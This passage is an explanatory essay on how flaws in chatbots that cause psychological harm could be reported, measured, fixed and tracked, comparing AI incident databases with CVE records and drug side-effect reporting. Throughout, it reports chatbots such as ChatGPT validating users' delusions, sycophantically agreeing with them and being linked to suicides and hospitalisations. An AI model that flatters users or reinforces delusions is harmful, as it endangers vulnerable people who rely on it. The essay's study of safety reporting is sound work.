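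Cattell and colleagues propose that an independent panel settle disputes about whether a report is valid. The panel would have to guard against researchers who run hundreds of conversations and submit only the worst ones, and against companies that reject sound reports by citing internal statistics nobody else can check. It could examine a company's confidential data without publishing it. Cattell and colleagues admit that such a panel departs significantly from the CVE system, in which companies such as Apache make the initial decision about their own products.

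The last part of the design is automatic verification. A researcher would submit the inputs that trigger the flaw, and software would run them against the model to see whether the behaviour occurs. The software would keep the inputs and repeat the test periodically, because a problem fixed in one model may return in a later one. Some failures would need no statistics. For example, the authors think people should report Google's image software labelling a Black person as a gorilla even if it happens once. The same would surely apply to a chatbot reply that encourages suicide.

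*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues, focuses on how reports are made. In Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre says people who find a flaw can currently either email the developer, after which the report may vanish, or shame the company on social media. Neither ensures that anyone fixes the problem.

The standard flaw report is modelled on software security reports and includes the details a developer needs to reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it is. Researchers who use it would follow good-faith rules, such as not harming users and protecting privacy. For a report about a delusion, the useful details would include the product and date, the full conversation, any stored memories, how many attempts the researcher made, and how many failed. A family member could not supply most of this, so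 the form would also need to allow partial reports, without treating them as proof of a repeatable flaw.

Longpre, Appel and colleagues want developers to offer a safe harbour that covers account bans as well as lawsuits, since a promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has lost access. Bans matter particularly for research on psychological harm because a tester has to write like someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality, often for hours and across many accounts, and automated moderation may well flag that as a violation of the company's terms.

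The most ambitious part of Longpre's plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a clearing house that would pass reports to every affected company and track what each one did. In April 2025 the team was building a prototype website for reports and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners. The centre could work together with Cattell's panel fairly easily, since the panel would decide whether a report is valid before the centre decides who needs to see it.

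### Showing that the flaw exists

Both proposals depend on someone measuring how often a chatbot fails. Suppose a research group writes 300 long test conversations in which a simulated user gradually develops a delusion, and reviewers find that the chatbot validated the delusion in 9 of them, or 3 percent.

The true failure rate may be higher or lower, because another 300 conversations would probably not produce exactly nine failures. One common way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's 95 percent interval. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of conversations and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

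[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 9 failures in 300, the plausible failure rate is about 1.6 to 5.6 percent. The group can report with some confidence that the flaw is real, though the highest plausible rate is more than three times the lowest.

A failure that occurs in 3 percent of conversations is easy to miss. An employee who receives the report and tries ten conversations has a 74 percent chance of seeing no failure, since 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74, and might then close the report as impossible to reproduce. The employee would need to try 99 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires that attacks which hijack an agent work at least half the time. If the company applied the same bar to psychological harm, it would reject a report of this failure, even though a popular chatbot with a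 3 percent failure rate could reinforce delusions in many people.

The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the 300 conversations are independent and resemble real use. If the group invented 30 users and ran ten conversations with each, all nine failures might involve the same user. The model would then fail nine times out of ten with one kind of delusion and handle the other 29 users well, which needs a different fix from failures spread evenly across all 30. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly mark 1 percent of good conversations as failures, about three of the nine are not failures.

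Ordinary users cannot run an experiment like this. Brooks had one conversation, and 300 conversations of that length would total about 300 million words. A workable system would therefore let a user submit a single transcript and leave the repeated testing to the developer, a research group or an independent panel.

### What "fixed" can mean

If the developer changes the model and the research group then runs 300 new conversations without a failure, the change almost certainly helped. If the failure rate were still 3 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 conversations would be about 1 in 9,000. But the rate may still be above zero.

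If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so 300 conversations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean conversations gives an approximation of this upper limit.

| Conversations with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
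|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A developer that promised fewer than one failure in 1,000 conversations would need about 3,000 test conversations without a failure to support the claim. If it ran only 300, a model that still failed once in 200 conversations would pass more than a fifth of the time.

"Fixed" could also mean several different repairs. The developer might block the phrases in the report, which would do little for a user who describes the same delusion differently. It might retrain the model, or add a separate program that interrupts worrying conversations. Cattell and colleagues would count the added program as a legitimate repair, because they judge the complete system rather than the model inside it. But a company that uses the same model in its own app without that program still has the flaw.

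Test conversations lose their value if the developer also trains on them, since the model may learn those examples without becoming safer in general. Cattell and colleagues want reports to be easy to add to both training and testing data, and a developer who does this needs to keep some conversations out of training. The developer should also test for false alarms, because a model that treats every odd idea as a symptom would pass a test made up entirely of delusions but would be insulting and useless to a physicist with an unusual theory. An announcement that a flaw is fixed should give the model version, the number of new conversations tested, the failures in them and the rate of false alarms.

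### Why the same conversation may not fail twice

Long conversations are hard to reproduce because a chatbot's earlier replies become part of the input for its later ones. A small difference near the beginning can lead to a very different conversation 100 messages later. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so even identical messages can get different answers. According to Longreads, Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models, told the New York Times that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that the conversation has become absurd and correcting course. A tester who pastes only the user's last message into a new chat leaves out the earlier conversation, which may have caused the failure.

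Memory creates a similar problem across conversations. Brooks's lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to track past conversations. If a chatbot draws on stored details about a user, a transcript of one chat does not contain everything that shaped its replies. A developer who types the same words into a new account may get a sensible answer and wrongly conclude that the user exaggerated.

Silent updates make flaws even harder to reproduce. A model's behaviour may change from one day to the next, as Cattell and colleagues point out, and users rarely know which version they have. A researcher who finds a flaw on Monday may be unable to reproduce it on Thursday, and won't know whether the developer fixed it or removed it by accident while changing something else. With a 3 percent failure rate, the flaw could well still be there and have failed to appear by chance.

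In-product feedback, which Google prefers, has an advantage over emailed screenshots. SecurityWeek notes that such reports should include the model, the context and other metadata, and software could collect all of these automatically. With the user's consent, a good reporting button would save the whole conversation, the stored memories and the exact model version, then give the user a reference number. The developer could then try to reproduce the behaviour, and someone in Brooks's position could tell whether the report existed. The developer would also have to keep the old version available for testing, at least until the investigation ended.

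### Whether to keep the flaw secret

The usual 90-day secrecy period suits vulnerabilities that customers cannot guard against without a patch. But a user who learns that a chatbot tends to reinforce delusions, such as paranoid beliefs, can immediately stop using it or show the conversation to a friend or doctor. Relatives can also act on a warning, even when the user will not.

Waiting also allows more users to be harmed. If 1,000 people a day had conversations like those in the invented test, a 3 percent failure rate would mean about 30 reinforced delusions a day, or 2,700 over 90 days. Project Zero's seven-day deadline for vulnerabilities already under attack is a closer model than a 90-day deadline, because users run into a harmful tendency in a public chatbot without anyone planning an attack.

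The researcher still has reasons to delay publication briefly. The developer may find that the researcher's sample was unrepresentative or that the reviewers misread the replies, and a false alarm could frighten people who rely on the chatbot. A week or two should often be enough to rerun 300 scripted conversations, even if a full repair takes much longer. The researcher could then publish the general pattern and the failure rate while the developer works on the fix.

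The exact test scripts need more protection. Some users want a chatbot to agree with them, and the scripts could show them how to get a delusion confirmed. Published scripts may also end up in the training data of future models, which would make them unreliable as a test. Researchers can instead share the scripts only with the developer and an independent panel.

Current company rules lean towards secrecy. OpenAI asks people who report vulnerabilities to say nothing publicly while it works on a fix, and offers to agree a timetable once a "solution or sufficient mitigation" is in place. Anthropic asks for silence until it has given written confirmation. Neither policy sets a date after which the researcher may publish regardless. These rules cover security reports, and copying them for model behaviour would be a mistake, because a failure rate can keep falling for years without reaching zero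 and a company could always say the mitigation was not yet sufficient. A fixed period before publication, starting when the developer receives the report, avoids that argument.

### Telling other developers

Log4Shell was a flaw in one component, so Apache could fix it for everyone who installed the update. Flaws in AI models, however, can appear independently in several companies' products. Appel calls such flaws "transferable", since models trained on similar data or built in similar ways may share them. Sycophancy is probably one of them. If training on human ratings rewards agreement, as the state attorneys general argue, any developer that relies heavily on such ratings could end up with a sycophantic model.

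Sharing a report with other developers would take little effort compared with the harm it might prevent. Another developer could run the 300 conversations on its own model and soon learn whether the failure rate was 0 or 10 percent. Sharing is also less risky than in security, where attackers might learn of a vulnerability from any company that knows about it. Recipients would have to treat a clean result with caution, because conversations written to expose one model's faults may miss another's. They should treat the original report as a reason to test their models, but not as proof that all of them are faulty.

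Developers have for some time accepted the general idea of warning one another about risks. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an undated statement that refers to the AI companies' commitments to the White House, calls for a process for developers to share significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic said it was piloting this with other labs. Its bounty policy also leaves researchers free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to reporting vulnerabilities it finds in other makers' software, but it covers security problems in code. None of these documents specifically commits a developer to warn its competitors about a model that reinforces delusions.

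Piao and colleagues note that a flaw in an app built on another company's model may lie in the model itself, which the app's maker does not control, and that a researcher may not know which model it is. They recommend that app makers either forward reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they use and point researchers to the right policy. Developers should also report flaws to the companies that build on their models. If a developer finds that its model validates delusions in 3 percent of long conversations, a company selling that model as a companion needs to know before more users are exposed to this behaviour.

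## What public AI incident databases record

Allan Brooks never got his case to OpenAI's safety staff, but a public database has an entry on it, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). The database is a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's software found the story in the news, so the entry required no input from Brooks or OpenAI.

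The other large collection is the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs with human editors. Both depend almost entirely on journalists, and this affects which harms they record and how much an engineer can learn from an entry.

### Human editors: the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database grew out of a 2018 spreadsheet and was modeled partly on the CVE system, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Anyone can submit a public source, usually a news article, through a web form, and an editor reviews it. The database held 6,173 of these reports by May 2026, according to McGregor (2026) in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Most submitters have sent only one. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most prolific submitters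 are current or former editors.

Editors treat a report as evidence and an incident as an event, and they number only incidents. Before creating an incident, an editor must identify a specific event, an AI system, a causal link, some harm or near miss, and adequate evidence. To test the causal link, Atherton and McGregor (2026) suggest in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An editor can usually answer that for a fake video or a robotaxi crash, but even a psychiatrist with the full medical record might struggle to answer it for a psychosis that built up over weeks. The editors record allegations without claiming to settle them, which is why so many titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly".

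The editor then checks whether the event is already in the database. A later article, lawsuit or official finding about the same event goes under the existing incident number. For example, the AI Incident Database keeps the early coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut, the later wrongful death suit and a 2026 magazine article in one entry. A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm can become a "variant" of the earlier incident. A risk that has not yet produced an identifiable event is an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed the "issue" category because submissions that did not qualify as incidents had piled up in the database's review queue. It proposed the "variant" category because one system can cause many incidents.

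The finished entry has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system into use), the people harmed and the systems involved. The date should be when the harm happened. If nobody knows that, editors use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, the date of the article.

Developers can submit responses to incidents in the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, a full response would cover what happened, why, and what the company is doing to repair the damage and prevent a repeat, which is close to a post-mortem. Richards and colleagues found that only 48 of 962 incidents had a response by March 2025. Among incidents added since the scheme began in 2023, the share was 5.8 percent.

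### Automated screening: the OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor works without editors. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the steps that follow:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that look irrelevant.
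2. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated.
3. The same models label the individual articles, and the most common label wins.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, type of harm, severity and country from up to three of the articles.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

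All three models come from OpenAI, so the OECD relies on OpenAI's software to determine whether a news story about ChatGPT counts as an incident. This is an apparent conflict of interest, although the resulting entries do not portray ChatGPT favorably. The OECD does not independently verify the information, and developers have no chance to respond at any step. The OECD is working on an open submission process, based on the 29-criterion reporting framework it set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

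This method produces many more entries. The OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026, while the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July. But the OECD total includes items such as a Chinese minister's warning about AI and national security.

Some labels are plainly wrong. The OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) covers a study in which researchers tested five chatbots with simulated psychosis scenarios. No patient was involved, yet the software labelled the study an incident and described it as "a documented case of harm". An editor following Atherton and McGregor's guide would normally file a flaw found in testing as an issue.

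Grouping also fails when a story develops slowly. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. Lawsuits over a suicide usually come months after the death. The OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026) apparently concerns the death of Alice Carrier, a web developer from Montreal. The AI Incident Database dates that incident to 2 July 2025. The OECD's entry dates from June 2026, when news of the lawsuit broke, and places the event in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. A chart of harms by month or country would therefore differ between the two databases.

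Most other trackers are less independent than they appear. MIT's tracker uses language models to reclassify reports from the AI Incident Database, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It therefore misses any incident that database missed. The AIAAIC repository also collects public reports of incidents. The AI Vulnerability Database instead catalogues weaknesses in systems, and the AI Litigation Database catalogues court cases. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* notes that the main databases define incidents and harms differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

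### Incident 1253

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions", probably covers more people than any other psychological-harm entry in the database. The description begins with OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users each week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. It then cites a WIRED report that some people had gone to hospital, divorced or died after long conversations.

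The entry lists four reports. The WIRED article and the OpenAI post announcing changes to ChatGPT's default model are from October 2025. The others are a New York Times investigation of what OpenAI did when users lost touch with reality, and a 2026 Wall Street Journal article about Florida's lawsuit against the company. The incident date is 27 October 2025, when OpenAI released the estimate. The release itself harmed no one, and the harms described in the WIRED article happened earlier.

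The editors tagged OpenAI's post as the company's "post-incident response", so the same announcement is both the event that prompted the entry and the reply to it. Because the post is about an update and its performance across all users, it would be a poor post-mortem of any particular case. A researcher counting responses would still record one for this entry.

The field for harmed parties is also misleading. It lists "ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation", but OpenAI only estimated how many users show signs of a crisis, and many of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT. The word "alleged" above the field only partly corrects this.

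### One entry, one person or a hundred thousand

The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* page lists Incident 1253 alongside entries about single deaths. It also lists Incident 975, which covers at least 10,000 chatbots and is based on one trade-press article. Incident 1106 is between these in scale, covering several users' delusions in one entry.

| Entry | What it covers | Reports attached |
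|---|---|---|
| 1192 | The death of Adam Raine | 8 |
| 1190 | The death of Sophie Rottenberg, whose mother wrote about it in the New York Times | 2 |
| 1106 | Several users, with a death, an arrest and psychiatric commitments among the outcomes | 4 |
| 975 | At least 10,000 chatbots, with no figure for users | 1 |
| 1253 | An estimated hundreds of thousands of users a week | 4 |

Removing Incident 1253 from these five incidents would lower the count by only a fifth but exclude nearly all the people they cover. If journalists wrote up 50 separate cases next year and OpenAI published no estimate, the database could gain 50 incidents and appear to show a sharp rise in harm. Counting reports would also mislead, because Adam Raine's death has twice as many reports as Incident 1253. Adding up people would not work either, since someone in a group entry may also have their own entry and be counted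 twice.

Paeth and colleagues describe harms spread across a population as among the hardest to analyse, but they chose to record them anyway. Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide is stricter. They want editors to file aggregate studies as issues rather than incidents if the studies report a pattern without identifying particular events. OpenAI's estimate alone would not qualify as an incident under that rule, though the entry might still qualify because WIRED reported hospitalisations and deaths. Reclassifying the entry would count hundreds of thousands of people as zero incidents instead of one, which is no more informative.

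The OECD has the same difficulty. Its entry on Brooks counts once, as do *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), about a study of 19 users' chat logs, and *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), about dozens of patients. Another OECD entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents*, summarises much the same kinds of harm and may well include some of the same people.

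Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a figure for exposure, the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. The database entries cannot provide that figure. Even simple trends in the counts are unreliable. Between May and July 2026, the editors added 148 incidents, including 11 in a group on chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. Atherton (2026) cautions in *AI Incident Roundup* that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, the same batch contains a run of entries from Kosovo because Atherton had searched for them.

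### What the news leaves out

The best evidence on the news stories behind these entries comes from Hudon and colleagues' 2026 review in JMIR Mental Health, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. They searched Google News in English and French for stories linking a specific psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 separate cases.

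Hudon and colleagues could code severity for 61 articles. The outcome was suicide in 35 of them (57 percent) and psychiatric hospitalisation in another 12. In the abstract, they call the 61 articles "cases", which cannot be right because there were only 36 cases. Their methods section states that they analysed media reports rather than the underlying events. The 57 percent is therefore a share of articles, not of cases, and it gives no indication of how often chatbot users die.

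The distinction between articles and cases matters because newspapers cover some cases more than others. Suppose ten outlets each publish one article about the same suicide, and another outlet publishes one about a hospitalisation. Ten of the 11 articles, or 91 percent, would be about suicide, although it was the outcome in only one of the two cases.

Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, family testimony in eight, and police or medical documents in only one. A complete chat log is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it cannot show whether the user was already ill, had stopped sleeping or was taking drugs. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another explanation for the harm. Many of these cases may have medical records that journalists did not see.

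Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Even if none of the other 26 articles did, the share would be 59 percent. Hudon and colleagues suggest that lawsuits get coverage because a legal complaint gives a reporter a story, named people and documents to quote. A death is also easier to report than a slow decline. Someone who spends every evening with a companion app and gradually stops seeing friends has no specific incident date to report and probably hasn't hired a lawyer. A patient who recovers from a delusion may prefer to keep it private.

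All 71 articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, although the search went back to November 2022. Hudon and colleagues looked only at the first 100 results for each query, and Google's ranking probably favoured recent stories. Another search would change the exact percentages, but the emphasis on deaths and court cases would probably remain.

The titles in Atherton's roundup show a similar slant. Ten of the 11 entries in the chatbot group involve a death, an attack, threats, a suicide attempt or a medical emergency. The other is about an 11-year-old exposed to sexual, violent and self-harm content. None of the titles mentions dependence, one of the main harms that worry the state attorneys general.

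### Compared with a CVE record

A security team can act on a CVE record and the severity score that usually accompanies it, but would get much less from Incident 1253.

| | Log4Shell, CVE-2021-44228 | Incident 1253 |
|---|---|---|
| What the number identifies | One fault in one component | A company estimate and a range of reported harms |
| Affected version | Every version from a 2013 test release up to the fix | "ChatGPT", "Chatbots" and "Large language models" |
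| Severity | 10.0 out of 10 | No field |
| Fix status | An upgrade that customers can install | No field, though OpenAI's attached post describes an update |
| Maker's confirmation | Apache confirmed the fault and assigned the number | OpenAI's general post, tagged as a response |

Some entries are more precise about the version, such as the one on Adam Raine, which names GPT-4o. But that name does not identify which version of GPT-4o Raine was talking to on a given day. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially and keep its brand name.

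The OECD's entries do include severity, but a language model infers it from news articles. By 2024, outside researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had added more detailed descriptions of harm to 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Neither approach is close to the method for scoring security vulnerabilities, which uses eight questions with fixed weights.

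The lack of a fix status is a more serious problem for users. Someone who reads that a chatbot confirmed a person's delusion in 2025 will want to know whether it still confirms delusions. An entry can include a company's statement that it changed the model, but no field records whether anyone tested the change.

Adding fields would solve only part of this because an incident number, unlike a CVE number, identifies an event rather than its cause. One sycophantic model might cause 20 incidents, and nothing in the database would link them to it. Variants come closest to doing so, but an editor needs to know that two incidents have similar causes, and news articles seldom reveal them. Richards and colleagues describe an exception outside the database, in which a researcher identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, largely because public authorities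 had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most chatbot cases have had no comparable investigation.

### What the databases do well

A developer cannot keep its product out of either database, which is an advantage over the CVE system. There, the maker often decides whether a report gets a number, and OpenAI has ruled out numbers for model behaviour altogether. Incident 1253 may be a clumsy record, but it gives journalists, regulators and researchers a common reference for something that has no CVE identifier.

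The AI Incident Database is also a careful archive that keeps allegations, company statements and later court action together, and anyone can download the data. Its Kosovo entries preserve local reports that a search of international news would probably miss. The OECD's monitor is quicker and broader, and useful for following press attention. The OECD uses it this way in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which tracks how coverage shifts among 14 themes.

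Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call independent databases a good first step, but argue that they lack industry support and often the information needed to prevent a repeat. Richards and colleagues accept that criticism but use the data to study who responds after something goes wrong. They found that having an identifiable company to blame often did not lead to more accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew few or no formal responses. Deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the strongest demands for new laws. The study's sample of 48 incidents that drew a response is small and comes from the news, so this is more a lead for further research than a firm result.

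The variant feature could also record harm that was never reported publicly, because a variant, unlike an ordinary incident, does not need outside coverage. A user could submit their own experience under an existing entry. The pages for incidents 975, 1106 and 1253 all accept variants, but none lists any.

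## How drug regulators collect and test reports of side effects

Public AI incident databases rely mainly on journalists for reports of harm, whereas drug regulators take reports directly from patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers. The oldest drug reporting systems date from the 1960s. Specialists call this work pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval to find harms that trials missed.

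Drug trials miss some harms partly because they are small. Even if none of 3,000 trial patients has a seizure, the drug could still cause seizures in one in 1,000 people, or 1,000 of every million who take it. Test conversations with a chatbot have the same limit when they show no harm. Many trials also exclude people with other illnesses and end after a few months.

### Who can report, and what a report needs

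Suppose a nine-year-old boy in Leeds starts taking a new asthma tablet and begins having violent nightmares a week later. His mother can report this online, by app or by phone to the Yellow Card scheme, run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, she only has to suspect that the tablet is responsible. In the United States she would use MedWatch, the online form that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* recommends to consumers, caregivers and health professionals.

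Yellow Card reporting is voluntary, as MHRA's *Suspect an adverse reaction?* explains. Reports that patients, relatives, clinicians or users choose to send in are called spontaneous reports. Patients, parents and carers now send more of them than any single group of health professionals, according to MHRA's *Yellow Card*. Some new medicines carry a black triangle in their leaflets, and the MHRA wants to hear about every suspected reaction to these, however minor.

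Regulators in Europe, the United States and elsewhere share a guideline on what a report must contain. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) is the version from the European Medicines Agency, and the FDA has adopted the same text as FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*. A valid report needs four things:

- an adverse event, meaning a bad outcome after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it
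- a product that might be responsible
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter

"Identifiable" means there is reason to believe a real person exists. US companies replace the patient's name with a code before sending a report to the FDA. If one of the four elements is missing, the company has to try to obtain it.

Allan Brooks's complaint to OpenAI would probably have passed this test, which does not require a failure rate or a model version. He named the product, described what had happened to him, and was both the patient and the reporter.

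### The manufacturer's 15 days

The mother might complain to the manufacturer instead. The company's deadline for telling the regulator depends on whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected.

An event is serious if the patient dies, is in immediate danger of dying, goes into hospital or has to stay there longer, or suffers a lasting or significant disability, or if it results in a birth defect. Another medical event can also count if it might lead to one of these outcomes without treatment. Both the guideline and eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the current US rule, give drug dependence as an example. Seriousness depends on consequences, so a severe headache that passes in an hour may not qualify. A delusion that puts someone in hospital is serious by this definition, so replacing the software severity score doesn't require a new scale.

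An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it, or mentions only something milder or vaguer. The boy's nightmares are probably not serious, so the company could include them in a periodic report. US manufacturers submit these reports every quarter for three years after approval, then every year. If a hospital admitted him with hallucinations and the label listed only disturbed sleep, the case would be serious and unexpected. The company would then have to report it within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It would also have to investigate and send any new facts within 15 days of learning them.

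A drug company has less discretion over what it reports than Apache has over CVE identifiers. It must forward a serious, unexpected case from a patient or doctor even if it believes the drug was not the cause. In return, under the US rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it is one. The company must keep its records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug if the company fails to report.

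Companies also have to look for reports on websites, apps and chat rooms they control. Under the guideline, the time limit for reporting starts when someone posts enough information for a valid report, even if no employee has read it. A similar rule for AI developers could apply broadly, since users describe their crises to the chatbot itself.

### Pooling the reports

For years, the FDA stored reports of drug side effects in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026 it launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), without changing what companies must submit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The FDA had been processing about six million reports a year across seven databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. It now publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter, with identifying details removed.

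Staff translate each reporter's words into a standard medical vocabulary called MedDRA, so that "screaming in his sleep" and "bad dreams every night" can count as the same kind of event. This would be impossible if every company kept its own categories.

National regulators also send reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which began in 1968. It held more than 40 million reports from over 160 countries at the end of 2024, according to the database profile *VigiBase* (2026). A reaction reported three times in Britain may be reported 60 times worldwide. The same case may be entered more than once, because the mother, the doctor and the manufacturer can each report it. An archived FDA page warns that the agency's database, FAERS, contains many duplicate and incomplete reports.

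### Looking for a signal

Regulators can't read millions of reports looking for patterns, so they use statistics to decide where to look first. A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a possible new harm and calls for investigation but doesn't prove cause. One of the simplest tools for finding signals is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis developed on Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001).

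The PRR compares how often an event appears among the reports on one product with how often it appears among the reports on all the others. In an invented example, 30 of 200 reports on one product mention nightmares, against 40 of 1,000 reports on everything else:

| | Reports that mention the event | Reports that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | *a* = 30 | *b* = 170 | 200 |
| All other products | *c* = 40 | *d* = 960 | 1,000 |

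PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (30/200) ÷ (40/1,000) = 0.15 ÷ 0.04 = 3.75

Nightmares make up 3.75 times as large a share of this product's reports as of the other reports, which gives a PRR of 3.75. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the product and the event were unrelated. A value of 4 is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the value here is about 37. The 95 percent interval for the PRR runs from about 2.4 to 5.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

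The PRR formula doesn't include how many people take the drug, so a PRR of 3.75 doesn't necessarily mean that users are 3.75 times as likely to have nightmares. The PRR would be the same whether the 30 reports came from a drug with 20,000 users (1.5 reports per 1,000 users) or one with ten million (three per million).

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) can also change when the harm does not. Suppose the manufacturer stops the drug from causing an unrelated rash, and 100 rash reports disappear from the product's total. Nightmares would then account for 30 of 100 reports, and the PRR would double to 7.5, although no more people were having nightmares. The ratio can also miss real harm if many of the other products cause nightmares too, because their reports raise the rate used for comparison and may keep the ratio near 1.

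Most signals turn out to be reactions that doctors already know about. When Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs with high levels of reporting, they found 481 signals. 70 percent were known reactions, 13 percent were probably effects of the disease the drug was treating, and 17 percent, or about 82 signals, needed further evaluation.

To evaluate a possible side effect, reviewers first read the reports. They may then search other countries' databases, ask the manufacturer for data or commission a study of medical records, which can show how many people took the drug, a figure the reports lack. If the evidence supports the concern, the FDA can change the label, warn the public, restrict the drug's use or, in rare cases, remove it from the market, as NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety* describes.

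### Judging a single case

An assessor reading the report on the boy in Leeds would check whether the nightmares began after the first tablet, whether he was taking anything else, whether he had slept badly before, and what happened when he stopped taking the tablets. Specialists call stopping the drug a dechallenge and restarting it a rechallenge, and the US reporting rule includes a field for the result of each. If an event ends when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it, that is among the best evidence a single case can provide.

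The Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, is based on this reasoning and has ten questions, with points for each answer. The boy's case would get 2 points because the nightmares began after he took the drug, 1 if earlier research had already established the reaction, and 1 because the nightmares stopped when he stopped taking it. It would lose 1 point because asthma itself can disturb sleep. The total of 3 makes the drug a "possible" cause. If the nightmares came back when he took the tablets again, the case would gain 2 points, and the total of 5 would make the drug a "probable" cause.

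The arithmetic is less objective than it looks, since two assessors may disagree over whether asthma is a plausible alternative cause. Psychiatric events are especially hard to assess because moods and delusions come and go without any drug, so a patient may stop the tablets just as an episode is ending anyway. After a suicide, assessors cannot observe whether stopping the drug helps, and restarting a drug that may have made someone suicidal would usually be indefensible. Regulators therefore accept reports without such proof, as *Yellow Card reporting for healthcare professionals*, from AWTTC, the Welsh centre that promotes the scheme, makes clear.

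A user who recovers after giving up a chatbot has undergone a kind of dechallenge, which means stopping a drug to see whether the side effect goes away. But these users often start treatment, sleep more and see more of their families in the same week, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

### Missing reports and sudden surges

Most adverse events never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared spontaneous reports with more thorough counts. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported. The rate was lower for serious reactions in some studies of general practice, but still about 80 percent. Suspected reactions in children are also under-reported, according to the MHRA's *Support Yellow Card*.

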